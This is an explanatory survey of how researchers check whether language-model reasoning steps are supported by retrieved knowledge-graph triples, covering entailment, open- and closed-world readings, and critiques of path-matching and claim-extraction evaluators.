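# Unsupported Claims in Language-Model Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs, and How to Detect Them

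## What it means for a reasoning step to be supported by retrieved triples

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Turku, located_in, Finland). The subjects and objects are the nodes of the graph, and the relations are the labelled links between them. A language model working alone answers questions from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which has gaps and goes out of date. Researchers therefore retrieve triples relevant to a question, put them in the model's prompt and ask the model to reason from them to an answer.

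The model then writes a trace, a series of steps that ends in the answer. Some steps have no basis in the triples, and some conflict with them. The answer can still be right, so anyone who checks only the answer will miss these faults. Detecting them requires checking the steps against a definition of when a set of triples supports a sentence.

### Graphs, questions and retrieved facts

Most experiments in this field use Freebase or Wikidata, two large collaborative graphs. Freebase has 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, according to *Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020). Its last version dates from August 2015, so some of its triples are now out of date. Knowledge-graph question answering is the task of using the facts in such a graph to answer questions asked in ordinary language. *A Survey on Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021) explains that the harder questions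 involve conditions and arithmetic, or require a path (a chain of triples in which each one starts where the last one ended).

Three question sets recur, all over Freebase. *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) presents WebQSP, which contains 4,737 fairly simple questions, each with a formal query that returns the answer when run on the graph. In *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) built ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set of 34,689 harder questions, by automatically extending WebQSP queries with more links and conditions and paying crowd workers to reword the results. Gu and colleagues' GrailQA contains 64,331 questions and tests whether a system can handle new combinations of relations, and relations it never met in training. All three sets supply correct answers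 and queries, but no judgments on the steps a model writes along the way.

There are two common ways of getting triples to the model. In the first, a separate retriever scores the triples around the entities in the question and passes the best ones to the model in a single batch. SubgraphRAG, for instance, passes the top 100. In the second, the model follows links through the graph itself, one at a time. The best-known system of this kind is Think-on-Graph (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

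Think-on-Graph starts from the entities that the question mentions, such as Canberra. A fixed query lists every relation attached to Canberra, and the model keeps the three that look most useful, here "capital of", "country" and "territory". A second query fetches the entities at the far end of those relations, and the model again keeps the best. If the model judges that the paths collected so far are enough to answer the question, it answers. Otherwise, it extends the paths by another link. With three paths and a limit of three links, this takes at most 22 calls to the model, and Sun and colleagues counted 14.3 on average for CWQ. GPT-4 answered 67.3% of WebQSP questions correctly with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 82.6% with Think-on-Graph.

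If the search reaches its limit of three links without finding enough evidence, the model answers from memory alone. Sun and colleagues found that roughly 20% of correct answers rested on memory only, and about 7% combined memory with the retrieved paths. In one of their examples, the question is which party holds the majority in Australia. The graph has no "majority party" relation, but the search finds the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese). The model then reaches the correct answer by recalling his party from memory, a step that no retrieved triple supports.

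Giving the model a large batch of triples does not remove the problem. *ProgRAG* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes retrieval errors, where the answer is missing from the retrieved material, from reasoning errors, where the answer is there but the model still gets it wrong. SubgraphRAG's hundred triples reduced retrieval errors but left many reasoning errors.

### Five claims about Norvik Labs

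An invented case shows where the difficulties lie. The question is "In which country was the founder of Norvik Labs born?", and the model receives five triples:

- (Norvik Labs, founded_by, Ana Reyes)
- (Ana Reyes, born_in, Turku)
- (Turku, located_in, Finland)
- (Norvik Labs, headquartered_in, Oslo)
- (Ana Reyes, advised, Jon Berg)

It writes a trace that makes five claims, a claim being the smallest statement that one can check by itself:

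1. Reyes founded the company.
2. She was born in Finland.
3. She studied in Helsinki.
4. The company is based in Turku.
5. Berg advised Reyes.

It answers "Finland", which is correct.

Claim 1 restates the first triple, so it is supported. Claim 2 is not in the list, but it follows from the second and third triples if one accepts a rule for joining them: if x was born in y, and y is located in z, then x was born in z. Few people would object to this rule, but it is not part of the triples, and the same pattern fails for other relations. For example, the mayor of a city located in Finland is not the mayor of Finland.

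Claim 3 is absent because no triple mentions Helsinki or anyone's studies, and no sensible rule lets us infer the claim from the triples. It may well be true, and it doesn't conflict with the triples, but it is still unsupported.

Claim 4 contradicts the fourth triple, which places the headquarters in Oslo, only under two assumptions. The first is that a company can have just one headquarters. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a survey, uses the term "functional" for such a relation, which allows only one object per subject. The second is that different names refer to different things. Many graph formalisms let two names refer to the same thing, and in those a functional relation with two objects implies only that Oslo and Turku are the same place.

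Claim 5 reverses the last triple. If advising can be mutual, Berg may also have advised Reyes, and the claim is unsupported. If advising is asymmetric, meaning that two people can never advise each other, the claim is contradicted. For a symmetric relation, such as "nearby", the reversed claim would be supported. People also get direction wrong. Gu and colleagues checked 100 of the questions that trained graduate students had written for GrailQA and found three that did not match their queries, mostly because the writer had misread a relation's direction. Sun and colleagues reverse a relation in an example of how to turn triples into sentences, rendering (Canberra, capital of, Australia) as "The capital of Canberra is Australia."

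The support rate is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims checked. Here it is 2 out of 5, or 40%. A checker that does not accept joined triples would count claim 2 as unsupported, giving the same trace a rate of 1 out of 5, or 20%.

| Claim | Triples alone | With the joining rule | With the joining rule and the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reyes founded the company | supported | supported | supported |
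| 2. She was born in Finland | unsupported | supported | supported |
| 3. She studied in Helsinki | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| 4. The company is based in Turku | unsupported | unsupported | contradicted |
| 5. Berg advised Reyes | unsupported | unsupported | contradicted |
| Support rate | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Between the last two columns, two verdicts get worse but the rate stays the same, because it counts a harmless addition and a flat contradiction equally. The rate also doesn't reflect which claims the answer depends on. "Finland" depends only on claims 1 and 2, so the other three could be removed without affecting it. If the model had skipped claim 2 and argued that someone who studied in Helsinki is probably Finnish, the answer would still have been correct, but its basis would have been much weaker.

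The share of reasoning that counts as supported also depends on whether we count claims or steps. In GRACE, a benchmark of human-labelled reasoning steps, a step passes only if every claim in it passes. If the model had put claims 1 to 3 in one sentence and claims 4 and 5 in another, both steps would fail, and a trace with 40% of its claims supported would have no supported steps.

### Entailment from triples and rules

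The formal version of "follows from" is entailment. Write T for the set of retrieved triples and R for the accepted rules. A rule has a body and a head, both of them patterns with variables, and every variable in the head must also occur in the body. The joining rule looks like this:

(x, born_in, y) and (y, located_in, z) → (x, born_in, z)

We apply a rule by finding every way to replace its variables with names so that all the triples in its body are present, then adding its head with the same replacements. We start with T₀ = T, and each pass forms Tₖ₊₁ by adding to Tₖ everything the rules yield from it. The rules introduce no new names, so the set eventually stops growing. *Knowledge Graphs* calls the final set the least model of the rules over the graph, written R\*(T). A claim c follows from T by the rules exactly when c is in R\*(T).

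For Norvik Labs, the first pass adds one triple, (Ana Reyes, born_in, Finland). The second pass adds nothing, because no triple locates Finland inside anything larger. R\*(T) therefore has six triples, which include only the first two of the five claims.

Rules of this kind can only add triples, so they can never show that a claim is false. A checker with nothing but joining rules has two verdicts at its disposal, supported and unsupported. For the third it needs constraints such as "one headquarters per company", and a more general definition. Call a model of T any possible state of affairs in which all the triples hold along with all the accepted rules and constraints (this is the logician's sense of "model" and has nothing to do with language models). As long as T has at least one model, there are three cases:

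- The claim is supported if it holds in every model of T.
- It is contradicted if it holds in none.
- It is unsupported if it holds in some and fails in others.

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the same division, treating contradiction as a question of consistency rather than retrieval. Searching for a path that supports a claim is different from checking whether the claim contradicts known facts, and failing to find a path does not show a contradiction.

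Rules and constraints can also conflict. Someone might reasonably add the constraint that a person has only one birthplace. Together with the joining rule, this implies that Turku and Finland are the same place or, if different names must refer to different things, leaves T with no model. The usual repair is to split the relation in two, one for the city of birth and one for the country. Real graphs contain thousands of relations (6,265 in the part of Freebase that GrailQA draws on), and working out compatible rules and constraints for each takes a lot of work.

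When all the kinds of rules and constraints that *Knowledge Graphs* lists are allowed together, no algorithm can decide entailment correctly for every input. Practical systems often use limited rule sets, so that reasoning always finishes but sometimes misses a valid conclusion. Such a system may label a reasoning step "unsupported" only because it has too few rules to derive it.

Many evaluations have no written rules for what counts as support and leave the decision to a judge, a language model that labels another model's output. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) ask their judge whether a list of triples entails a further triple, contradicts it or leaves it open. If triples in the list contradict each other, the judge must choose "leaves it open". On a sample of 100 cases with triples as evidence, the judge agreed with people 75% of the time, compared with 84% when the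 evidence was passages of text. The sample is small and the people could also be wrong, but disagreement in a quarter of cases is high for a measuring instrument. The prompt doesn't specify whether a company may have two headquarters, for example, so each judge, human or machine, must decide.

A logic engine avoids this problem, but a person or program must first translate the sentence into a triple, and the translation can be wrong. The one-headquarters constraint applies if "is based in Turku" becomes (Norvik Labs, headquartered_in, Turku), but not if it becomes (Norvik Labs, has_office_in, Turku). Kekatos and colleagues warn that a solver's guarantee covers only the formula it received, so an undetected mistranslation produces a "confidently wrong certificate".

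### What a missing triple means

Claim 3 was unsupported because nothing in the list is relevant to it. A stricter reader might call it false, which is an old disagreement in database theory. Whatever is absent from the graph is false under the closed-world reading and unknown under the open-world reading. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a graph with no link from Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. On the closed reading he was not in the film, and on the open reading he may or may not have been. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) argues that a 1977 paper settled the controversy by showing how to convert closed-world questions into open-world ones, so that users can pick the reading they want.

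The choice changes the Norvik verdicts. Under the closed-world assumption, claims 3, 4 and 5 are all false, even without further assumptions about headquarters or advising. Under the open-world assumption, claim 3 stays unknown no matter what constraints one adds.

The locally closed reading is a middle course in which someone declares the record complete for only some relations. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) turns it into a fixed procedure. A claim is true if the facts and rules yield it. If they don't, it is false if the record explicitly denies it and missing otherwise. A missing claim is unknown under the open reading and false under the closed one. Under the locally closed reading, it is false if its relation was declared complete and unknown otherwise. If a business register guaranteed that headquartered_in was complete, claim 4 would be false and claim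 3 would remain unknown.

The open reading, which treats a missing triple as unknown rather than false, is nearly always right for retrieved triples. A retriever that keeps the best hundred triples drops the rest by design, and Think-on-Graph discards all but a few relations at every link. A fact missing from the prompt may therefore still be in the graph, and even one missing from the graph may be true. Yet with methods that score a claim by searching for a supporting path, Kekatos and colleagues report that people routinely treat a missing path as evidence that the claim is false.

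Language models do not reliably distinguish the readings, even when the prompt states which one to use. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios and posed each one three times, changing only the reading. The correct label depends on the reading in 192 of them. Mistral Medium 3.5 labelled 95.6% of all instances correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 78.5% of those 192 scenarios. Its typical mistake was to answer "unknown" about a relation that the prompt had declared complete. Llama 4 Scout scored 18.2% and Llama 4 Maverick 99.3%, and Maverick's score suggests that the questions were clear. The scenarios came from templates and the instructions were explicit, so the experiment measures how well models follow a stated reading. A judge whose prompt omits the reading has even less guidance, and models are in much the same position in studies that deliberately delete triples.

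### Support, truth and the model's own reasoning

Context faithfulness is whether the triples support a step. It is easy to confuse with whether the step is true in the world, and with process faithfulness, which is whether the step reflects how the model reached its answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) defines a step as context-faithful if each claim in it is directly supported by the supplied material or is a valid deduction from that material alone. Claim 2 meets this definition, which does not require the material to be correct.

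Whether a step is supported does not determine whether it is true. If Reyes did study in Helsinki, claim 3 is true but unsupported, like the prime minister's party in the Australian example. Sun and colleagues also give an example of a step that was fully supported but wrong. Asked for the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, the model answered "Bright House Field", following a triple that contained an outdated name for the stadium. A checker that compares steps with triples will always miss such an error, because the error is in the graph itself.

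Whether a step is supported is also separate from whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, though this difference is harder to see. Suppose the model learned during training that Ana Reyes is Finnish, selects "Finland" immediately, and then writes a chain of steps through Turku. The retrieved triples support every step, but the model didn't use the chain to reach its answer. Alternatively, the model might infer that Reyes is probably Finnish because she studied in Helsinki, and write exactly that. The trace then accurately describes the model's reasoning, but its main claim is unsupported.

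Whether a trace is true is also separate from whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Finland is the only country in the five triples, so a model could answer by picking the only country and then write true sentences that had nothing to do with its choice. Conversely, a model that has learned incorrectly that Turku is in Sweden, writes this and answers "Sweden" because of it has reported its reasoning accurately. Reading the trace can't show whether it matches the model's process, so researchers who study process faithfulness change the trace or the input and check whether the answer changes, or they examine the model's internal signals.

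Published figures do not always separate these questions. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a response as a hallucination if any statement in it is inconsistent with objective facts or with the retrieved triples. They found hallucinations in an average of 29.65% of responses across three systems, including Think-on-Graph. The stadium answer would count as a hallucination, even though the model followed the triple. The rate therefore combines model errors, which call for better reasoning, with graph errors, which call for better data.

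Pham and colleagues measured context faithfulness by itself, using documents instead of triples. In their test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer, so an evaluator who checked only final answers would have passed them. The figure may not hold for ordinary traces, because they chose traces on which automatic judges disagreed.

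## Matching a chain of thought to a path in Freebase

*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to grade the steps of a chain of thought as well as its answer. Six language models from 2023 answered CWQ and GrailQA questions from memory, without access to the graph. A program then matched each reasoning step to a triple from Freebase and checked whether the triples formed a path from the question to the right answer.

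Nguyen and colleagues call a trace faithful if its facts are correct, each step starts where the last one ended, and the final answer is right. The models were given no context, so this is different from context faithfulness, which means agreement with the context provided.

### Recognising a valid path

The researchers first built reference paths from the formal queries in CWQ and GrailQA. They rewrote each query to return the triples it uses instead of the answer, then searched those triples for paths from an entity in the question to an entity in the answer. For "People from the country that contains Corfu speak what language?", the path runs from Corfu to Greece to the Greek language. They dropped questions that need only one triple, which left 1,421 from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA. Most of these (1,386 and 1,528) need two triples.

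The first test measured whether a model can tell a valid path from an invalid one. The model received a question, its correct answer and a path, and replied yes or no. Some paths were valid, and the researchers had corrupted others by replacing entities at random, shuffling the triples, or substituting a path from a different question.

With no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on CWQ ranged from 74.76% for Qwen 7B to 92.79% for Vicuna 33B, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the models can recognize valid reasoning. The detailed results support this less well. The reported accuracy is a plain average over four kinds of path, three of which are bad, so a model that always answered "no" would score 75%. LLaMA2-Chat 70B came close to this, scoring 77.96% by rejecting more than 95% of each kind of bad path but also 81% of the valid ones. When the prompt included worked examples, the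 same model accepted 92.5% of valid paths but also 68% of the paths taken from other questions. Without examples, ChatGPT did better, accepting 70% of valid paths and rejecting at least 93% of each bad kind.

Every triple in the shuffled paths is still true, so a model can reject these paths only by detecting that the order is wrong, which is a different task from checking support.

### Grading the model's own trace

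In the second test the models wrote the reasoning themselves. The prompt contained five solved questions, the new question, and an instruction to write numbered steps followed by "So the answer is (...)". The program set aside responses that broke this format, along with those containing phrases such as "cannot" or "unknown", which it counted as refusals.

The program then looked for the triple that each step was about. It used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The program embedded each step and every triple in the graph, with the triples written as strings such as "Ana Reyes born_in Turku". For each step, it fetched the ten triples whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to the step's embedding. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it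 equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

Similarity alone sometimes picked triples about the wrong entities, so the program rescored the ten candidates with a formula that also looks for names:

score = (similarity + head match + tail match) / 3

The head is the triple's subject and the tail is its object. Each match runs from 0, if the name does not appear in the step at all, to 1, if it appears in full. The highest-scoring triple then stood in for the step, and the resulting path had to pass three checks:

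1. Every triple scores at least 0.7. Otherwise the trace contains a factual error.
2. The head of each triple is the tail of the one before. Otherwise the trace is incoherent.
3. The answer matches the correct one.

The program also computed an edit distance, the number of steps one would have to add or remove to turn the model's path into the closest reference path. This gives partial credit to a trace that gets one link right and misses another.

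### What the score lets through

The formula gives each name as much weight as the similarity. If a step names both entities of some triple, its score is (similarity + 2) / 3, which reaches 0.7 when the similarity is only 0.1. Two sentences that share two names will nearly always be more similar than that, so the relation between the entities hardly affects the score. If one name scores zero, the total cannot exceed 2/3, and the step fails however high the similarity is. In practice, an absent name scores slightly above zero because some of its letters appear in the step. For example, "Turku" gets about 0.2 against "Ana Reyes was born in Finland" because both contain an "r".

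The Norvik Labs triples show the effect:

| Step | Triple it is compared with | Similarity needed to pass | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Reyes founded Norvik Labs | (Norvik Labs, founded_by, Ana Reyes) | 0.10 | supported |
| Ana Reyes sued Norvik Labs | (Norvik Labs, founded_by, Ana Reyes) | 0.10 | unsupported |
| Jon Berg advised Ana Reyes | (Ana Reyes, advised, Jon Berg) | 0.10 | unsupported, or contradicted if advising is asymmetric |
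| Norvik Labs is based in Turku | (Norvik Labs, headquartered_in, Oslo) | about 0.85 | contradicted, if a company has one headquarters |
| Ana Reyes was born in Finland | (Ana Reyes, born_in, Turku) | about 0.90 | supported, with the joining rule |

The method usually detects wrong entities but almost never detects wrong relations. It is also likely to reject the claim about Finland, which is supported, but only by two triples combined.

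Algorithm 1 in the paper's appendix confirms the formula, although it looks for names only in the ten triples nearest to the step. A triple with a similarity of 0.1 would first have to be among those ten. That would never happen in the whole of Freebase, but the researchers used a much smaller graph, which they made by combining the triples that their questions' queries had returned. Few triples in such a graph mention any given pair of entities, and a step that names both entities will usually retrieve one of those triples, whatever the step says about the entities.

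It is also unclear which score the program compared with 0.7. The main text specifies the combined score, but the appendix's pseudocode for checking a path uses the similarity alone. The pseudocode may not match the program that was run, because its edit-distance routine starts at zero and accepts only smaller values, so it could never produce the distances that the paper reports. If the similarity alone had to reach 0.7, the claim about suing might fail. The reversed claim about Jon Berg would probably still pass, because it uses almost the same words as the triple.

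Later work on embeddings supports this. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared small edits that reverse a statement's meaning, such as adding "not", with complete rewordings that preserve it. The reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons. In a controlled design it moved the embedding more in 29 of 36, so embeddings do reflect negation, but the effect is small compared with that of changing most of the words. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) identifies swapping subjects and objects as another edit that a similarity threshold handles badly. It also finds that training embeddings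 to distinguish such edits makes them worse at general retrieval.

The reference paths lose the direction of relations even before the embedding. In Freebase, the relation "administrative_divisions" links a country to its parts, so Greece is the subject and Corfu the object. The reference path starts from Corfu, so it lists Corfu as the subject but keeps the relation's name, which would literally mean that Greece is a division of Corfu.

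In one of the paper's examples, the program accepts a match with the wrong relation. Asked where the main artist of a concert tour was raised, the model wrote "Rihanna was raised in Barbados". The program matched this to a triple giving her nationality as Barbadian, and the paper lists the reasoning as correct, even though a citizen of a country may have grown up elsewhere.

One fix is to score the relation separately, so that two matching entity names can't make up for a wrong relation. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) does this when comparing a model's triples with reference triples, labeling a pair "relation mismatch" if the entities agree but the relation differs. But it first sets aside every pair with high overall similarity, so a reversed triple may never reach the relation check.

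### Answer scores and reasoning scores

Nguyen and colleagues report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of successes among the responses the program could grade, and recall is the share of successes among all responses, including refusals and badly formatted ones. A model that often refuses to answer therefore has a lower F1 score.

| Model | CWQ answers | CWQ reasoning | Gap | GrailQA answers | GrailQA reasoning | Gap |
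|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.45 | 25.18 | 11.27 | 16.35 | 2.12 | 14.23 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.52 | 19.38 | 13.14 | 13.35 | 1.63 | 11.72 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.39 | 27.38 | 13.01 | 18.83 | 2.13 | 16.70 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.50 | 15.92 | 28.58 | 18.26 | 0.95 | 17.31 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 49.80 | 33.98 | 15.82 | 22.05 | 2.88 | 19.17 |
| ChatGPT | 49.85 | 37.13 | 12.72 | 23.69 | 4.17 | 19.52 |

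The average gap was similar on CWQ (15.76 points) and GrailQA (16.44 points), but the underlying results were very different. A trace must reach the right answer to count as valid, so dividing the reasoning score by the answer score roughly estimates the share of right answers that came with an accepted trace. For ChatGPT, this share was about three quarters on CWQ and one in six on GrailQA. Excluding Vicuna would lower the average gap on CWQ to 13.19 points.

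The paper claims that the gap grows with model size. On GrailQA it does, apart from the order of the two 7B models. On CWQ, ChatGPT has the second-smallest gap, although the paper treats it as by far the largest model, at 175 billion parameters (a figure OpenAI has not confirmed). The GrailQA pattern is also weak evidence, because all the reasoning scores there are below 5. The gap is therefore close to the answer score, which naturally rises with model size. ChatGPT has the highest share of right answers with an accepted trace on both datasets. Larger models may know the answer without needing to reason, as the researchers suggest, but these figures don't show that they do.

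They also tried two other ways of prompting. In the first, the worked examples included a plan, the sequence of relations that leads to the answer, which raised ChatGPT's reasoning score on CWQ from 37.13 to 38.60. In the second, they sampled four responses and reported the best performance among them, which gave 40.73. Some of that second gain comes from having four attempts, and a user without the answer key could not pick out the best one.

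### The check against people

To test the program, two doctoral students who had worked with knowledge graphs graded 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions. Measured against their labels, the program achieved an F1 of 89.28 at identifying faithful reasoning and 90.80 at identifying unfaithful reasoning.

When the program accepted a trace, the students agreed 95.42% of the time, so it can't have accepted wrong relations very often in this sample, even though the formula allows it. A model usually has the relation roughly right and is more likely to name the wrong person or place. The program was too strict more often than too lenient, and it rejected about 16% of the traces that the students accepted. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise ChatGPT's reasoning score on CWQ to about 42 and shrink its gap from 12.72 points to under 8. This rough estimate from a small sample suggests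 that a good part of the gap came from measurement error.

The students were given the reference paths and told to mark a trace as incorrect if it used an entity or relation outside those paths. Their agreement can therefore show only whether the program compared traces with the reference paths correctly, not whether those paths were a fair standard. The students also did not check any GrailQA responses, nearly all of which the program rejected.

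### Agreement with Freebase

Because the models never saw the graph, a rejected step means either that what the model recalled differed from the triples in Freebase or that the program failed to match the two. It doesn't show that the model ignored or distorted evidence. The same trace might have passed if the prompt had included the triples.

The step may also be true. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the graph is complete, which is the closed-world reading. Their reduced graph makes this assumption harder to defend because it leaves out most of what Freebase contains. A model that reached the right answer through facts that no query used would be marked wrong.

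They also acknowledge assuming that each step corresponds to one triple and that each question has one correct answer. They found that nearly all steps in their experiments fitted a single triple, perhaps because the worked examples encouraged short steps. Steps in ordinary traces are more likely to combine several claims. For example, "Ana Reyes, who was born in Turku, founded Norvik Labs" contains two claims, and the program would match only one of them.

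Many questions do not form a single chain. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is which nation borders Bolivia and has an army above a certain size. The sample reasoning lists Bolivia's neighbours and picks Brazil without mentioning the army. The plan supplied for the same question uses a relation about river basins that happens to connect the two countries in the graph. A path from the question to the answer can therefore pass this test without justifying the answer.

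The answer keys also contain errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples from 16 question sets by hand and judged only 49.33% of 300 CWQ answers and 30% of 60 GrailQA answers to be correct. For one CWQ question about a time zone, the listed answers are three forms of government. Such errors lower both the answer score and the reasoning score, so their effect on the gap between them is hard to predict.

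A trace can also fail this test without containing an unsupported claim. The model was asked which currency is used in the country that once used the Brazilian cruzado. It wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989 and that Brazil is where it was used, then correctly answered "Brazilian real". The program matched both steps to the same triple and reasonably rejected the trace, because no step links Brazil to the real. The support rate would not reflect this omission.

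### Paths made of real links

Any method that compares free text with a graph after the text is written has to work out which triples a sentence refers to. AprèsCoT, a framework presented in the University of Waterloo thesis *A Framework for Explaining LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, has to do this too. *Theseus in the Graph* (Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by making the system walk through the graph. The system starts at an entity named in the question and can follow only existing links, so its path is already a list of triples. An evaluator can compare that list exactly with a reference path by counting the link insertions, deletions and replacements needed to make the two match.

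*The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) applied this to eight small language models without using embeddings. At each entity, the model saw a numbered list of outgoing links, chose one and decided whether to stop. On a small graph of family relations, Ministral 3 8B reached the right entity most often, on 94.1% of questions, compared with 91.1% for Gemma 4 E4B. But Gemma's paths were closer to the reference paths, with an average of 0.158 edits compared with 0.208 for Ministral.

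They also ran a Think-on-Graph-style search that kept only one path. On a larger graph, Qwen3 8B's path ended at the right entity for 54.7% of questions, but its written answer was right for 70.0%. So for at least 15% of questions, the model answered correctly even though its path ended at the wrong entity. Nguyen and colleagues reported the same kind of mismatch, but this search reveals it without requiring anyone to guess which triple a step meant.

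Even when a path can be compared exactly with a reference, good reasoning doesn't have to match it. On the family graph, a program was told the answer and took the shortest route to it, following only real triples. Its paths still needed an average of 2.1 edits to match the reference paths, which were only about 2.6 links long. The models in this set-up can only choose links that exist, so they cannot invent facts, the main error that a checker of free-text reasoning has to catch.

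## Splitting an answer into triples and testing each for entailment

Nguyen and colleagues' program chose a triple for each step largely by matching names, so a step with the wrong relation could still pass. Another method splits the answer into triples and uses an entailment model to check whether the evidence supports each one. It requires neither a reference path nor the correct answer. Sansford, Richardson and colleagues developed this method at Amazon to check summaries of news articles (*GraphEval*, 2024), and later systems have kept its basic design.

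### From answer to verdicts

First, a language model reads the answer and lists its claims as triples, a step called claim extraction. Sansford and colleagues prompted Claude 2, a 2023 model, to find the entities, work out which expressions refer to the same entity, and list the relations between entities. Earlier extractors relied on grammatical patterns. According to *TRIAGE* (2026), language models have largely replaced these extractors because patterns work poorly on varied wording and on relations that are implicit or spread over several sentences.

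The evidence must also be readable by an entailment model. News articles already are, but retrieved triples must be converted into sentences. *KGHaluBench* (2026) does this with a prompt that gives the entity's type along with the triple and forbids the model to reword the name or the fact. A mistake in this step makes every later test unreliable. If the sentence reverses the relation, as in Sun and colleagues' Canberra example, a correct claim may be marked as contradicted.

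The entailment model then compares the evidence with one claim and returns probabilities for entailment (supported), contradiction (contradicted) and neutral (unsupported), which add up to 1. Some systems merge the last two. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds the probabilities of contradiction and neutral and treats the sum as the probability of a hallucination. A language model prompted to act as a judge can also classify claims this way.

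Finally, the program combines the verdicts. GraphEval flags an answer if at least one triple has a probability above 0.5 of being inconsistent with the evidence. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use a graded rule. They cut the source into passages of several sizes and give each claim c a score:

score(c) = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction)

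Each maximum runs over all the passages. The answer's hallucination score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores, or 1 if any claim scores zero or less. A claim that the source never mentions has low probabilities of both entailment and contradiction, so it scores close to zero, and a tiny difference can decide whether the answer passes. Suppose nine claims score 0.9 and a tenth, which the source doesn't mention, scores 0.01. The answer scores 0.43 and passes at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the tenth claim scores −0.01 instead, the answer scores 1 and fails.

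The next table shows the expected results for the Norvik Labs trace if the program tested each claim against one retrieved triple at a time.

| Extracted claim | Closest evidence | Expected verdict | Verdict with the joining rule and constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ana Reyes, founded, Norvik Labs) | Norvik Labs was founded by Ana Reyes | supported | supported |
| (Ana Reyes, born in, Finland) | Ana Reyes was born in Turku | unsupported, unless the model has learned where Turku is | supported |
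| (Ana Reyes, studied in, Helsinki) | none | unsupported | unsupported |
| (Norvik Labs, based in, Turku) | Norvik Labs is headquartered in Oslo | contradicted | contradicted |
| (Jon Berg, advised, Ana Reyes) | Ana Reyes advised Jon Berg | hard to predict | contradicted |

This is better than matching names, because "Ana Reyes sued Norvik Labs" would now fail. But the verdict on the headquarters still depends on the constraint that a company has only one headquarters, which nobody gave to the model. An entailment model learns such assumptions from its training examples, and its users can't list them or turn them off individually.

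### Gains from splitting

Sansford and colleagues tested GraphEval on three sets of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the original article: SummEval (1,600 summaries), QAGS-C (235) and QAGS-X (239). They ran three entailment models, first on whole summaries and then on the extracted triples. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Random guessing would score 50.

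| Entailment model | SummEval (63 words on average) | QAGS-C (49 words) | QAGS-X (18 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The average gain, weighted by the size of each set, was 6.2 points. Splitting made almost no difference on the shortest summaries, which contain few facts to separate, and it helped the strongest of the three models least. Part of the gain may come from the rule for combining verdicts. Both versions used a threshold of 0.5, but a summary with ten triples has ten chances to exceed it, so GraphEval probably flags more summaries. Tuning the threshold for the unsplit version would have shown how much this matters.

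Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), also at Amazon, arrived at much the same design in *RefChecker*. Their checker keeps all three verdicts. They collected human labels for 11,000 triples extracted from 2,100 responses, which let them compare units of different sizes. Compared with checking whole responses, checking triples raised macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the three verdicts) by about 10 points, and checking sentences raised it by about 5. Short free-form phrases did worse than sentences, partly because they overlapped. The comparison may have favoured triples, because people had labelled those rather than sentences or phrases.

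### Where extraction goes wrong

The Norvik trace uses "the company" and "she" in place of names. The name Norvik Labs appears only in the question, but GraphEval's extraction prompt contains only the answer. The extractor would therefore return (Ana Reyes, founded, the company), which doesn't identify the company for the entailment model. Adding the question to the prompt fixes this. Rykov and colleagues' extractors process each sentence separately, so they would receive "She studied in Helsinki" without the name that "she" refers to.

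An extractor can also correct a mistake without anyone noticing. If it has learned that a company's headquarters are in Oslo, it may write "Oslo" where the answer says "Turku", and the error disappears before the check. For this reason, Oukelmoun and colleagues instruct their extractor to copy claims word for word.

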